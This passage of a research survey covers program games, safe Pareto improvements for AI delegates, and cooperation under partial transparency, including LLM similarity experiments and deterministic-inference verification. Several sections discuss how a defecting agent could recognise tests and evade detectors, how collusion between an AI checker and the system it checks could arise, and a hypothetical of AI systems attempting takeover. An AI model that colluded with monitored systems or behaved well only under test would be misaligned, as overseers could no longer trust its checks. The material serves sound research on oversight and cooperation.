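DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, don't need isomorphic play. They define an SPI as a transformation f of the players' programs. Whatever programs p the players would have submitted,

U(f(p)) ≥ U(p)

for every player, and for at least one choice of p somebody strictly gains. Their principals do have probabilistic beliefs about each other, and choose programs to maximise their expected payoff.

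The transformation wraps each player's original program, its default, in a renegotiation program:

```
RenegotiationProgram, given the opponent's program:
    if the opponent's program does not renegotiate:
        play the default against it
    work out what the two defaults would do to each other
    apply this program's improvement rule to that outcome
    if the opponent's rule gives the same improved outcome:
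        play this side's part in the improved outcome
    otherwise: play this side's part in the original outcome
```

An improvement rule takes an outcome and returns one that is at least as good for everybody. DiGiovanni's agenda has an example in which two AI systems, A and B, are negotiating over the values of a successor. A's default is to demand a 50 percent share no matter what. B's is to demand 80 percent and trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130 percent, so the defaults end in disaster. If both sides wrap their defaults, this happens instead:

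1. Each program checks that the other is a renegotiation program.
2. Each works out what the defaults would do. A would insist on 50 percent, B would insist on 80, and the device would go off.
3. Each applies its improvement rule. Both rules replace this outcome with one in which each side attempts a takeover without using any doomsday device.
4. The results match, so that is what the programs do.

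A struggle for control is still a bad outcome, but both sides prefer it to the device, and neither has lowered its demand. A gentler rule might replace a war with a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning as it would have had in the war. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a possible historical precedent.

Players may not want to join a safe Pareto improvement even if it makes everyone better off once everyone has joined. DiGiovanni and colleagues compare a wrapped program with its default against every opponent the player considers possible. If the opponent doesn't renegotiate, the wrapped program plays its default, and the result is the same as without wrapping as long as the opponent treats the two programs alike. The result is also the same if both renegotiate but their rules disagree. If the rules agree, the player does at least as well as before. Wrapping is therefore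 never worse in expectation, and they assume that players who are indifferent choose to renegotiate.

### What renegotiation assumes

Players in this setting commit simultaneously. This mainly assumes that each party is unified, meaning that it makes its whole commitment at one moment and no earlier version of it has already committed to something else. Real parties might announce a commitment early to influence the other side. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work in which the core argument doesn't seem to need simultaneity, but says this needs checking because moving first or second intuitively changes the incentives.

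Players must also be certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues find it implausible that a program would respond differently to two programs that treat it identically. B also has an incentive not to punish A if A offers B a better fallback only on condition that B doesn't bargain harder against participants, since B would lose the fallback by doing so. But DiGiovanni describes an objection, credited to James Faville and Lukas Finnveden. Agents may set their demands using crude information, such as whether the other side uses SPIs at all, because they worry that using detailed information would make them exploitable. An agent that doesn't use SPIs might then bargain harder against everyone who does. The assumption is therefore partly about preferences, since the other side's demands must not shift in response to a mere label, and partly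 about how much detail agents can see and are willing to use.

Verifiable counterfactual behaviour requires transparency. B has to check that A demands 50 percent, and also that A would have demanded 50 percent if B had stayed out. Otherwise A could demand 50 percent from outsiders and 70 from participants, and keep the benefit of the softer conflict for itself. In a program game B can check this, because A's default is part of the code that B's program reads. Oesterheld and Conitzer require much less transparency, since their delegates' reasoning can stay hidden. DiGiovanni and colleagues require this transparency, but they don't need to assume that delegates ignore labels. They still assume that everyone knows everyone's payoffs, and that a program can recognise from another program's code that the other program follows the renegotiation template. They leave relaxing both assumptions to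 future work.

DiGiovanni suggests that if a principal gives an AI system a surrogate goal and then leaves all the bargaining to it, the other side might only need to verify that the goal has changed. Some remaining doubt could be tolerable too, because the target can make the harmless threat more attractive to the threatener. Suppose Bob's delegate is as likely to give in when Alice threatens to burn $100 as when she threatens to spend $110 on hostile advertisements. Alice then has a reason to switch to the cheaper, harmless threat even if she isn't quite sure that the delegate will treat it as promised.

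### Bargaining harder because conflict is cheaper

Vojtěch Kovařík objected that these guarantees assume that the agents' policies stay fixed, but people who know that SPIs exist may choose different policies. He illustrated this with a merchant's caravan and bandits. The caravan's cargo is worth $10, and each side needs $1 for food. If the bandits attack with weapons and the caravan gives in, $2 worth of goods gets trampled and they split the rest, which leaves each side with a payoff of 3 after food. If the caravan resists, the goods are destroyed and both sides suffer injuries, which leaves each with a payoff of −2.

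Under the SPI, the bandits come unarmed and the caravan responds as it would have responded to weapons. If it would have given in, each side gets 4. If it would have resisted, the caravan keeps its goods and gets 9, while the bandits get −1 because they still have to eat. Kovařík then lets the merchant choose the caravan's policy and the bandit leader choose whether to use the SPI (the merchant's payoff comes first):

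| | No SPI | SPI |
|---|---|---|
| **Give in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Resist** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

In each row, the SPI is better for both sides. Without it, the merchant would tell the caravan to give in, since giving in gets the merchant 3 and resisting gets −2. With it, resisting gets the merchant 9 and giving in gets 4, so the merchant switches to resisting. The bandits still use the SPI, because when the caravan resists they get −1 with it and −2 without it. The only equilibrium is at the bottom right, where the bandits get −1 instead of the 3 they would have got if no SPI had been available.

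Readers may not sympathize with the bandits, who could farm instead for a payoff of 1, so Kovařík also replaced them with rangers who keep the forest clear of monsters. When the rangers quit, the merchant stops trading too, and the two sides get 0 and 1 instead of 3 each.

Kovařík argued that SPIs work fully as intended only if everyone behaves, outside the situation the SPI covers, as though SPIs didn't exist, though he didn't conclude that they are otherwise useless. This condition can be very hard to verify. A principal could make a delegate more aggressive without leaving a trace. Principals might also come to favour tougher delegates without meaning to, because toughness now has fewer downsides. Selection among delegates could have the same effect without anyone making a decision. The assumption therefore has to cover the people who train and choose the delegate as well as the delegate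 itself.

Oesterheld replied that he knew of the requirement and considered it less unrealistic than Kovařík did. He gave the example of two clients who sign a contract to pay their lawyers only according to the payoffs of the modified game. Even if the lawyers know exactly which harms are pretend, and a client begs his lawyer never to give in, the lawyer still earns most by playing the modified game well. Oesterheld conceded that a client might hire a more aggressive lawyer because of the arrangement. He also agreed that it would be a problem if he planned to hand his resources to an AI in 20 years and made many decisions differently in the meantime because he knew it would use surrogate goals. His reply is convincing for an isolated dispute with a delegate chosen beforehand, but weaker for an AI developer who retrains and replaces delegates all the time.

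### Two kinds of independence

DiGiovanni proposes two conditions that a party's demands could meet to reassure the other side. Both definitions are provisional.

Participation independence means that a party makes the same demands as it would have if the other side hadn't taken part in the SPI, so joining doesn't weaken the other side's bargaining position. In the simultaneous setting, renegotiation programs satisfy this automatically, because the players choose their defaults independently and wrapping a default in a renegotiation program doesn't change its demands.

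Foreknowledge independence means that a party makes the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't participate. A party can have participation independence without it. DiGiovanni's example is an agent that demands 60 percent whether or not the other side participates, but would have demanded only 50 percent if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't.

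The merchant is in this position as well. He picks the caravan's policy without seeing the bandits' choice, so their choice can't change it, and he satisfies participation independence. But he violates foreknowledge independence, because he would have told the caravan to give in had he known that the bandits would come armed. Participation independence protects the bandits only against losing by joining, so they can be right to join and still regret that SPIs were invented.

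DiGiovanni is less sure of the exact argument for foreknowledge independence, though some researchers in the field consider it important. One advantage is that an AI system that satisfies it won't have raised its demands in the hope of an SPI that the other side then declines. Both conditions require stable demands, which depend on the agent's preferences, and enough transparency for the other side to check them. Foreknowledge independence also requires the agent to be highly unified, because it covers decisions made long before any bargaining starts.

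The order of decisions therefore matters. If a developer gives an AI system a surrogate goal and then lets it set its own demands, the system stands to lose from the threats those demands might provoke. If the developer sets the demands first, knowing that threats will later target something harmless, the developer has no reason to limit the demands.

### Better than what?

Oesterheld also points out what he calls a gap in the justification for SPIs. An SPI in the Demand Game is better than the default for both countries, but these aren't their only options. Aliceland might prefer a third arrangement where Alice's instructions make her mind a clash less than Bob does, so that she demands more often. The definition of an SPI gives Aliceland no reason to settle for the symmetric version. The problem concerns the principals more than the delegates. As a remedy, Oesterheld suggests adopting the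 surrogate goal first and only then considering other commitments, which again depends on unity over time.

Renegotiation approaches the gap differently, by improving on whatever programs the players start from, so there is no special default. If Aliceland prefers a more aggressive program, it can wrap that program in renegotiation. DiGiovanni treats whether each player would choose in advance to join as a separate question, and the assumption about punishment applies there.

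There may also be several SPIs to choose from. Oesterheld and Conitzer add an unarmed action to the Demand Game that would let Aliceland annex the desert peacefully whenever both sides use it. Aliceland prefers the SPI that replaces war with this outcome, and Bobbesia prefers the original SPI, so they have to bargain again, this time over which SPI to use. Bobbesia can still avoid war by accepting whichever SPI Aliceland proposes, as long as that SPI can't be safely improved further. If the countries are in symmetric positions, a symmetric SPI may be the natural choice.

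DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution that doesn't require giving way like this. For example, two AI assistants might be arranging a meeting for their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. In the improved algorithm, each program lists all the outcomes it would accept after a clash, and a shared rule picks from those on both lists. Each side can safely include the third slot because it gives the other principal only 1, the same as conceding would, so offering it gives the other side no new reason to hold out.

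In general, under assumptions about punishment like those above, players have reason to use programs that guarantee each of them at least the worst payoff that player could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse. In this example, that payoff is 1 for each player. The paper also shows that players can fail to do any better than this. The algorithm depends heavily on transparency, because each program's list can vary with the rule the other program uses to make its list.

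The algorithm has a flaw, which DiGiovanni credits Lukas Finnveden with finding. It offers the fallback to any opponent that uses the same kind of algorithm, so an opponent risks little by renegotiating more aggressively. Offering the fallback only to opponents that don't do this appears to fix the flaw, but DiGiovanni has not yet confirmed that formally.

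## How much cooperation survives when agents see each other only in part?

CliqueBot, DupocBot and the renegotiation programs all read their opponent's complete code. Someone dealing with a deployed agent is more likely to have an inspector's report, test results or the name of the company that built it. Agents can still cooperate with such partial information if switching to defection would change what the other side sees.

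### An imperfect detector

This example uses made-up detection rates and the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from above, where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. An observer examines each player's program and flags it to the other side if it looks like a defector. The observer flags a defecting program with probability q and wrongly flags a cooperative one with probability f, independently on each side. Both players submit a program that cooperates unless the observer has flagged its opponent.

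Each program then cooperates with probability 1 − f, so A expects 3(1 − f) − (1 − f) = 2(1 − f). If A switches to "always defect", she stops paying the cost, and B's program cooperates only when the observer misses the defector. A then expects 3(1 − q). Cooperation therefore pays if

2(1 − f) ≥ 3(1 − q)

With no false alarms, the observer has to catch at least one defector in three. If the false alarm rate f is 0.1, the detection rate q must be at least 0.4, and each player gets 1.8 instead of 2. If f is 0.5, q must be at least 2/3, and each player gets 1. The required q also rises when cooperation benefits the other player less. If cooperating gave the other player 1.5 instead of 3, q would have to be at least 0.7 at f = 0.1.

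These rates are harder to meet than they look, because A chooses which defector to submit, so q has to be the detection rate for the one that is hardest to catch. Suppose the observer catches 95 percent of ordinary defectors, but A can write one that looks exactly like a cooperative program. The observer flags that one only with probability f, so A gets 3(1 − f), which is more than the 2(1 − f) it would get by cooperating for any f below 1.

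### Players who expect to be noticed

Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, study players who believe that others may notice if they change their plans. In their example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued costs p. Each firm must first discuss the decision with its board, and the decision leaks with probability ε. If a firm expects its rival to respond to a leak by suing as well, suing gains it r and costs it εp on average, so it doesn't sue when εp is greater than r. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might both benefit from spying on each other.

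Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, apply the idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who intends to cooperate believes that the other will cooperate with probability β, but will notice a change of plan with probability α and defect in response. If cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, the player expects βb − c from cooperating and (1 − α)βb from defecting. Cooperating is better when

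αβb > c

With b = 3 and c = 1, a player who is certain the other will cooperate (β = 1) needs the chance of being noticed, α, to be above one third, the same threshold as for the detector without false alarms. If the player thinks the other is only 50 percent likely to cooperate (β = 0.5), α must be above two thirds. If β is one third or less, no value of α is high enough.

α and β are beliefs, so they can be wrong. Capraro and Halpern use them to explain why people cooperate with anonymous strangers in laboratory experiments, where nothing leaks. They suggest that people bring expectations from everyday life into the experiment, and cite evidence that liars overestimate how easily others detect their lies. A delegate might cooperate because of a similar mistake. But a principal who knew the true chance of a leak could gain by replacing that delegate with one that defects, so the mistaken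 belief can't sustain a program equilibrium.

Even correct beliefs don't guarantee cooperation. Halpern and Pass ask what players might do if each player is rational, expects the others to stay rational even if that player changes plans, and so on. These assumptions rule out a strategy only if its best possible payoff is below another strategy's worst, with the test repeated after each round of elimination. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation passes the test because cooperating can give 2 and defecting can give 0, but defection passes too.

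### Undetectable deviations

Duclaux and colleagues model partial information in the program game by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. A belief is a list of possible opponents with a probability for each. It is determined by a transparency map τ, so if B submits program π, A's program receives τ(π). Under full transparency, τ(π) assigns probability 1 to π. If τ gives the same belief for every program, A's program gets no information about which program B submitted. A map that revealed only which company made an agent would give the same belief for all of that company's agents.

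Their central definition concerns what a player can change without the other side noticing. A has undetectable deviations if A can replace its program with one that looks the same to B's program and plays a given action on receiving a given belief. This must hold for every program A might submit, every belief that program might receive and every action in the game.

If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the game's pure equilibria, in which each player submits one program with certainty, are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. The proof is short:

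1. Take any pair of programs in equilibrium. Say A's program plays a and B's plays b.
2. Let x be A's best action against b. Some replacement for A's program looks the same to B's program and plays x on the belief that A's program now receives.
3. If A switches to the replacement, B's program gets the same input as before and still plays b. A therefore gets the payoff of x against b.
4. Because the original pair is in equilibrium, this switch can't help A. So a was already a best action against b.
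5. The same argument applies to B, so a and b form a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

Conversely, players can reach any pure Nash equilibrium of the original game by submitting programs that ignore their input and always play the equilibrium actions.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. The theorem also applies to the Demand Game, where both unarmed actions are strictly dominated. If Aliceland and Bobbesia can both deviate undetectably, neither disarms in any pure equilibrium, so the safe Pareto improvement is lost.

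Steps 1 to 4 use only A's ability to deviate, so A still defects in every pure equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma if she can deviate undetectably and B can't. B would get −1 by cooperating and can guarantee 0 by always defecting, so he defects too. One opaque player is therefore enough to prevent cooperation, even if the other is fully transparent.

A counting argument can sometimes show that a player lacks undetectable deviations. If a player has them, every group of programs that look alike must contain at least one program for each action. With eight programs and two actions, there can be at most four such groups, so a map that produces five different beliefs rules out undetectable deviations. The argument is little help with language-model agents, because there are far more possible agents than reports an inspector could write.

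### An experiment with eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues looked for the point between full transparency and undetectable deviations at which cooperation becomes possible. They used the eight programs from their simulations at full transparency. Four of these are DupocBot, CupodBot, a program that always cooperates and one that always defects. The other four simulate the opponent against simple test programs. One, for example, copies whatever the opponent does when it faces the program that always cooperates.

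Each program determines which of the possible opponents in its belief it would cooperate with, and cooperates if their combined probability reaches a set level of caution. Suppose DupocBot assigns probability 0.7 to facing another DupocBot and 0.3 to facing a program that always defects. It cooperates if its caution is 0.6 and defects if it is 0.8. This rule makes DupocBot exploitable, because it may cooperate with an opponent that turns out to be the defector.

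The researchers built the beliefs from two kinds of signal. Behavioural signals spread probability over programs that act like the real opponent against most of the eight programs. Syntactic signals spread it over programs whose code can be turned into the opponent's with few edits. Transparency is the average fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes, from 0 to 1. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits of information, so a transparency of 0.48 corresponds to about 1.4 bits.

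The table gives the lowest transparency, in steps of 0.01, at which full cooperation was an equilibrium outcome:

| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs need more transparency to cooperate. A program with a caution of 1 needs full transparency, because it must be certain before it cooperates and any weaker signal leaves some probability that the other program is "always defect". Syntactic signals need less transparency than behavioural ones when caution is 0.7 or less, but more when it is 0.8 or 0.9.

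Outcomes change abruptly at each threshold. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation is also an equilibrium outcome, and every simulated population of programs reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where the mix of programs kept cycling and mutual cooperation occurred about a fifth of the time.

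The exact thresholds mean little outside this experiment because they depend on which programs are included and on all of them having the same caution. They also assume that DupocBot's search fails in two pairings that depend on the unsolved problem about proof lengths. If it succeeds in both, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels it also appears in some ranges of low transparency and disappears again in between. There is also no theorem that greater transparency never reduces cooperation.

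The beliefs are also unusually reliable, because each one gives the highest probability to the program the opponent actually submitted. A program that picked the most likely candidate would therefore identify its opponent at any transparency above zero, so the thresholds depend on the decision rule as well as on the information available. An inspector of a real agent could judge the wrong candidate most likely.

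Duclaux and colleagues don't treat cooperation as desirable here. Some safety methods rely on AI systems to check each other, and cooperation between the checker and the system it checks would be collusion. Someone designing such a method would want to stay below the threshold.

### Similarity as a signal

Agents can cooperate even when each sees only one number about the other. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, two principals submit policies, and each policy receives only a measure of how differently the two make the present decision. In the simplest example, each policy is a threshold, and it cooperates if the reported difference is no greater than that threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy.

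If both thresholds are 1, the gap is zero, both policies always cooperate and each player gets 2. Suppose A lowers her threshold by d, where d is at most one half. The gap is now d, so B's policy cooperates with probability 1 − d, and A's with probability 1 − 2d. A gains 2d by cooperating less but loses 3d because B cooperates less, which leaves her with 2 − d. A larger cut leaves her with even less. Raising her threshold doesn't help either, because her policy already always cooperates and B's would cooperate less. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to choose 1, despite the noise. A can't deviate undetectably, because the gap depends on the same threshold that determines when her policy cooperates.

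The paper also proves a folk theorem. Any outcome that gives each player at least their minimax payoff is an equilibrium under some measure of difference, even if the measure can only be 0 or 1. This allows lopsided deals, as Tennenholtz's theorem does, but they require strange measures. Suppose the measure treats both players alike, counts copies as most similar and reveals little about very different policies. Then in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff, because a player who was getting less could submit a copy of the other's policy. Similarity therefore helps players decide among many possible deals, a problem that full transparency leaves open.

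The researchers also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate this way. They designed a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating is complicated, because a network has to produce outputs close to those of a particular mathematical function. Outputs close to a different function's count as defection. Mutual cooperation gave each player −1 and mutual defection −5. Two networks took turns learning to do as well as possible against each other.

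In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks ended at or near mutual defection, with an average payoff of about −5.3. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against randomly generated networks. Partial cooperation was the outcome in 26 of these runs, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.8. The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage, but partly unlearned this when they trained against each other. Training against random networks may also prepare a network poorly for an opponent that has learned to exploit cooperators.

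### Telling language models that they are similar

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine language models a similarity score between 0 and 100 percent and had them play a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. Six models always defected at 0 percent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 percent similarity, in 70 percent of its answers, and never cooperated at higher scores. The researchers took only ten answers for each setting, so the individual rates are rough.

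Some models treated the score as the probability b that the other player would make the same choice. With the payoffs used here, a player who switches from mutual cooperation to defection then expects 3(1 − b), so cooperating is better when b is above one third (one half in Kundu and colleagues' version of the game). This calculation relies on a disputed principle from evidential decision theory, that an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will choose. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice causes, so it should defect even against a copy of itself. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason causally, treating the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence.

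In the game with thresholds, a principal who changes the policy also changes the reported difference, but in this setup the score is fixed before the model chooses. If the score comes from answers to benchmark questions, Bob can tell his delegate to defect in the real game without changing its benchmark answers. This deviation is undetectable, and Bob benefits from it whenever the other model trusts the score. The models may cooperate because of how they reason about similarity, but their principals have no incentive to let them.

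Many of the models also relied on similarity scores that they should have ignored. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised it as noise, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100 percent. Anyone who can supply a false score could exploit this reliance. When models rated their similarity to others after reading the others' answers and reasoning, they gave high scores even on a difficult exam where their answers often differed.

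### Secrets and commitments

Agents may have good reasons to hide some things even when they want to cooperate. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, adapt an example about war. Country 1 proposes a division of territory, and Country 2 can accept or fight. Only Country 2 knows whether its army is strong. If Country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it makes a low offer. A strong Country 2 rejects the offer, and they go to war, which harms both.

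Country 2 could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences. Country 1 knows that the weak point is in one of two places. It won't risk an attack on a guess, but it would gain from attacking if it knew the location. A strong Country 2 may therefore refuse the inspection and fight instead. If it could prove its strength without revealing the weak point, it would do so, because silence would suggest weakness, and the war would be avoided.

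DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Country 2 commits to admitting the inspectors only if Country 1 has committed to an agreed division and to leaving the weak point alone. In general, each player reveals its private information only to players whose commitments fit the agreed deal. If a player deviates, the others punish it and withhold their private information from it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such commitments can support any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what it could get under this punishment.

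They also show how to do this with programs, by extending ε-GroundedFairBot. The extended program occasionally discloses its information and plays its part of the deal unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates the other programs to check that they disclose and cooperate. If M is the largest payoff in the game, a player who submits a different program can gain at most

M × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1)

For ε = 0.01, this is about 2 percent of M. The programs need a shared source of random numbers, and they must not be able to detect whether they are being simulated.

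This arrangement keeps facts about the players secret but requires their commitments to be fully readable. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no current institution or AI system is transparent enough for this. An agent's code may also contain the secrets it is meant to protect. They suggest keeping private information in a separate module, or putting copies of the agents in a sealed environment where they can read each other's full code but send out only their decisions. If a copy tries to send out a secret, the environment deletes everything inside it. Neural-network agents trained independently by different developers may also be unable to recognise each other's commitments.

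### What the other side needs to know

The amount of information agents have about each other is a poor guide to whether it will support cooperation. Alice might know who developed Bob's delegate, which model it runs on and how it answered every question in a public benchmark, and still not know whether Bob has instructed it to defect in this negotiation. A detector that caught 40 percent of defectors and raised false alarms 10 percent of the time would help her more, if Bob couldn't write a defector that evaded it.

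Similarly, testing deters defection only if the agent can't distinguish the real interaction from a test. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a program that behaves well on every test input can still do anything on other inputs. A defector that can recognize tests behaves like a cooperator in all of them, so q falls to f no matter how many tests Alice runs.

Alice could test Bob's surrogate goal by threatening some copies of his delegate with burning money and others with running the advertisements, then comparing how often they give in. But a delegate that recognised the tests could respond to both threats in the same way during them, then ignore a real threat to burn money.

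## Is having a model's weights the same as having its source code?

Suppose Bob wants Alice to trust his delegate, so he gives her a copy of its weights. The weights are only part of the delegate's program. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) suggests treating a language model as a program whose output depends on its architecture, weights, initial prompt and sampling settings. An agent also has a scaffold, tools and memory. Even if Alice gets all of this, most of it is billions of numbers that nobody can read line by line. What she can learn from them depends on how well she can compare the neural network with another, run it and prove things about it.

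### Comparing weights

Comparing is the easiest of these, because Alice can check that two copies of the weights are the same without understanding them. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that produce the same string. If the hashes of two weight files match, the files are almost certainly identical. A neural version of CliqueBot could therefore compare hashes instead of reading in a network as large as itself.

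But two delegates can run on identical weights while Bob's system prompt tells his to defect. To rule this out, the hash must also cover the prompt, scaffold, tool definitions and saved notes. The prompts would normally differ, and so would the hashes, because one delegate acts for Alice and the other for Bob. The players could avoid this as Tennenholtz did, by using one shared text with instructions for both sides.

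A small difference in the prompt can change a model's answers. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard template for one Llama model puts the current date into the system prompt. When tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6 percent of prompts got different answers on different chips, although the answers would otherwise have matched.

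Two models can also have different hashes even though they behave almost identically. Operators often round a model's weights to fewer digits to save memory, which changes the hash, as does a single step of fine-tuning. If the hash also covers a delegate's saved notes, two identical delegates stop matching as soon as one of them saves a new note. The players could agree to compare only the parts that stay fixed, but then Bob could hide an instruction to defect in a part they don't compare.

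### What a faithful run needs

Alice could instead run the delegate and see what it does. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe what must be the same for a run to repeat. Leaving out some of their notation, the model's output at each step is

Y = D(P(· | S), R)

where P gives the model's probabilities for the next token, D is the procedure that picks tokens, and R is the state of the random number generator. S is the agent's state, which includes its goal, conversation, memory, tools and surroundings.

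The weights give Alice P, but she still needs S and R. Bob can send her the prompt and the notes. But if the delegate looks up a price during the negotiation, its next step depends on that day's price. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, can't keep a web page from changing. They suggest replaying recorded tool outputs or using snapshots of the environment. A capable delegate might notice that a snapshot is out of date and realise it is being tested.

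Alice doesn't always need an exact replay, since ε-GroundedFairBot also works against opponents that randomise. She can run the delegate many times and count how often it makes each choice. Suppose she wants to check that the delegate gives in equally often to a threat to burn money and to a threat to run advertisements. Each run may be a whole negotiation, and if both rates are near one half, she needs about 770 runs for each threat to estimate the difference to within five percentage points with 95 percent confidence.

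### Different answers at temperature zero

If Alice wants to know what the delegate will do this time, she does need an exact replay. Operators can turn off random sampling by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable token. The same prompt should then get the same answer every time, but in practice it often doesn't.

For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

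These differences come from rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1. A server handles requests from several users in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one gets the higher probability. Bob's delegate might therefore answer differently when more people are using the same server.

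Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines so that the order no longer depends on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the time to answer 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds. Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a popular program for serving models. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that when one request in a batch of eleven needed an exactly repeatable answer, this mode slowed the whole server from 931 to about 415 tokens per second. Their system generates tokens at full speed, replays them in groups of a fixed size, and discards any that don't match. It does this extra work only for requests that need to be repeatable.

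Servers often save their intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way, which adds a hidden input besides batch size. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested how this reuse affects agents that use tools, with 80 tasks in each of ten configurations. Every run repeated exactly without reuse, but turning it on changed how 36 to 91 percent of the tasks went, depending on the configuration. When the researchers restored the saved results to the same state, repeated runs matched again, so the server was deterministic but its output depended on something outside the request. On a separate set of maths problems, some right answers became wrong and some wrong ones became right, with no detectable change in accuracy. This suggests that such variation would make Alice's simulations noisier without making the delegate look systematically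 better or worse.

Hardware also affects a model's answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, and found that answers at temperature zero varied among them. Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of additions in a model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, and got identical results on three generations of Nvidia chips. A more recent system, *BlockLock* (2026), guarantees identical results only if the hardware and software stay the same.

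Changing the software may not be necessary. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that ordinary serving software gives identical results when rerun if someone records the hardware, the software versions, the way the model is split across chips, and the batch size. The only exceptions were some routines for compressed models, in which the order of additions depends on which part of the chip finishes first. Cankaya also wrote an emulator that reproduces the results of several Nvidia chips bit for bit on an ordinary processor. It worked for a complete pass through a four-billion-parameter model.

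Exact replay is therefore possible for an operator who controls the server and keeps the right records. Customers of a commercial service usually can't do either. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that OpenAI's service occasionally gives different answers even with fixed seeds. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that this kind of variation hardly affects tokens with probabilities close to 0 or 1, but matters for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Alice would have the most trouble replaying a delegate that is about equally likely to accept or refuse, which is also when she would learn the most from a replay.

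### Paying to simulate

Even a perfect simulation costs something, and that changes how people use it. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can pay to find out what the other's agent will do. In their example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and considers letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble each make $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes everything, including the profit. Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI first, and then trusts it only if it cooperates in the simulation. The AI can't tell whether it is in a simulation. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first:

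| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Simulate** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the last row, Alice walks out in every equilibrium. With it, there is still no equilibrium in which the AI always cooperates. If it did, Alice would have no reason to pay for simulations, and once she stopped, Bobble would do better by making its AI defect.

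There is an equilibrium in between, in which Bobble's AI defects 7 percent of the time and Alice simulates it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it blindly. Blind trust costs her an average of 0.07 × $100,000 = $7,000, the same as a simulation. Defecting earns Bobble an average of $150,000 × 1/6 = $25,000, the same as cooperating. On average, Alice gets $16,250 and Bobble gets $25,000, while both would get nothing if she walked out.

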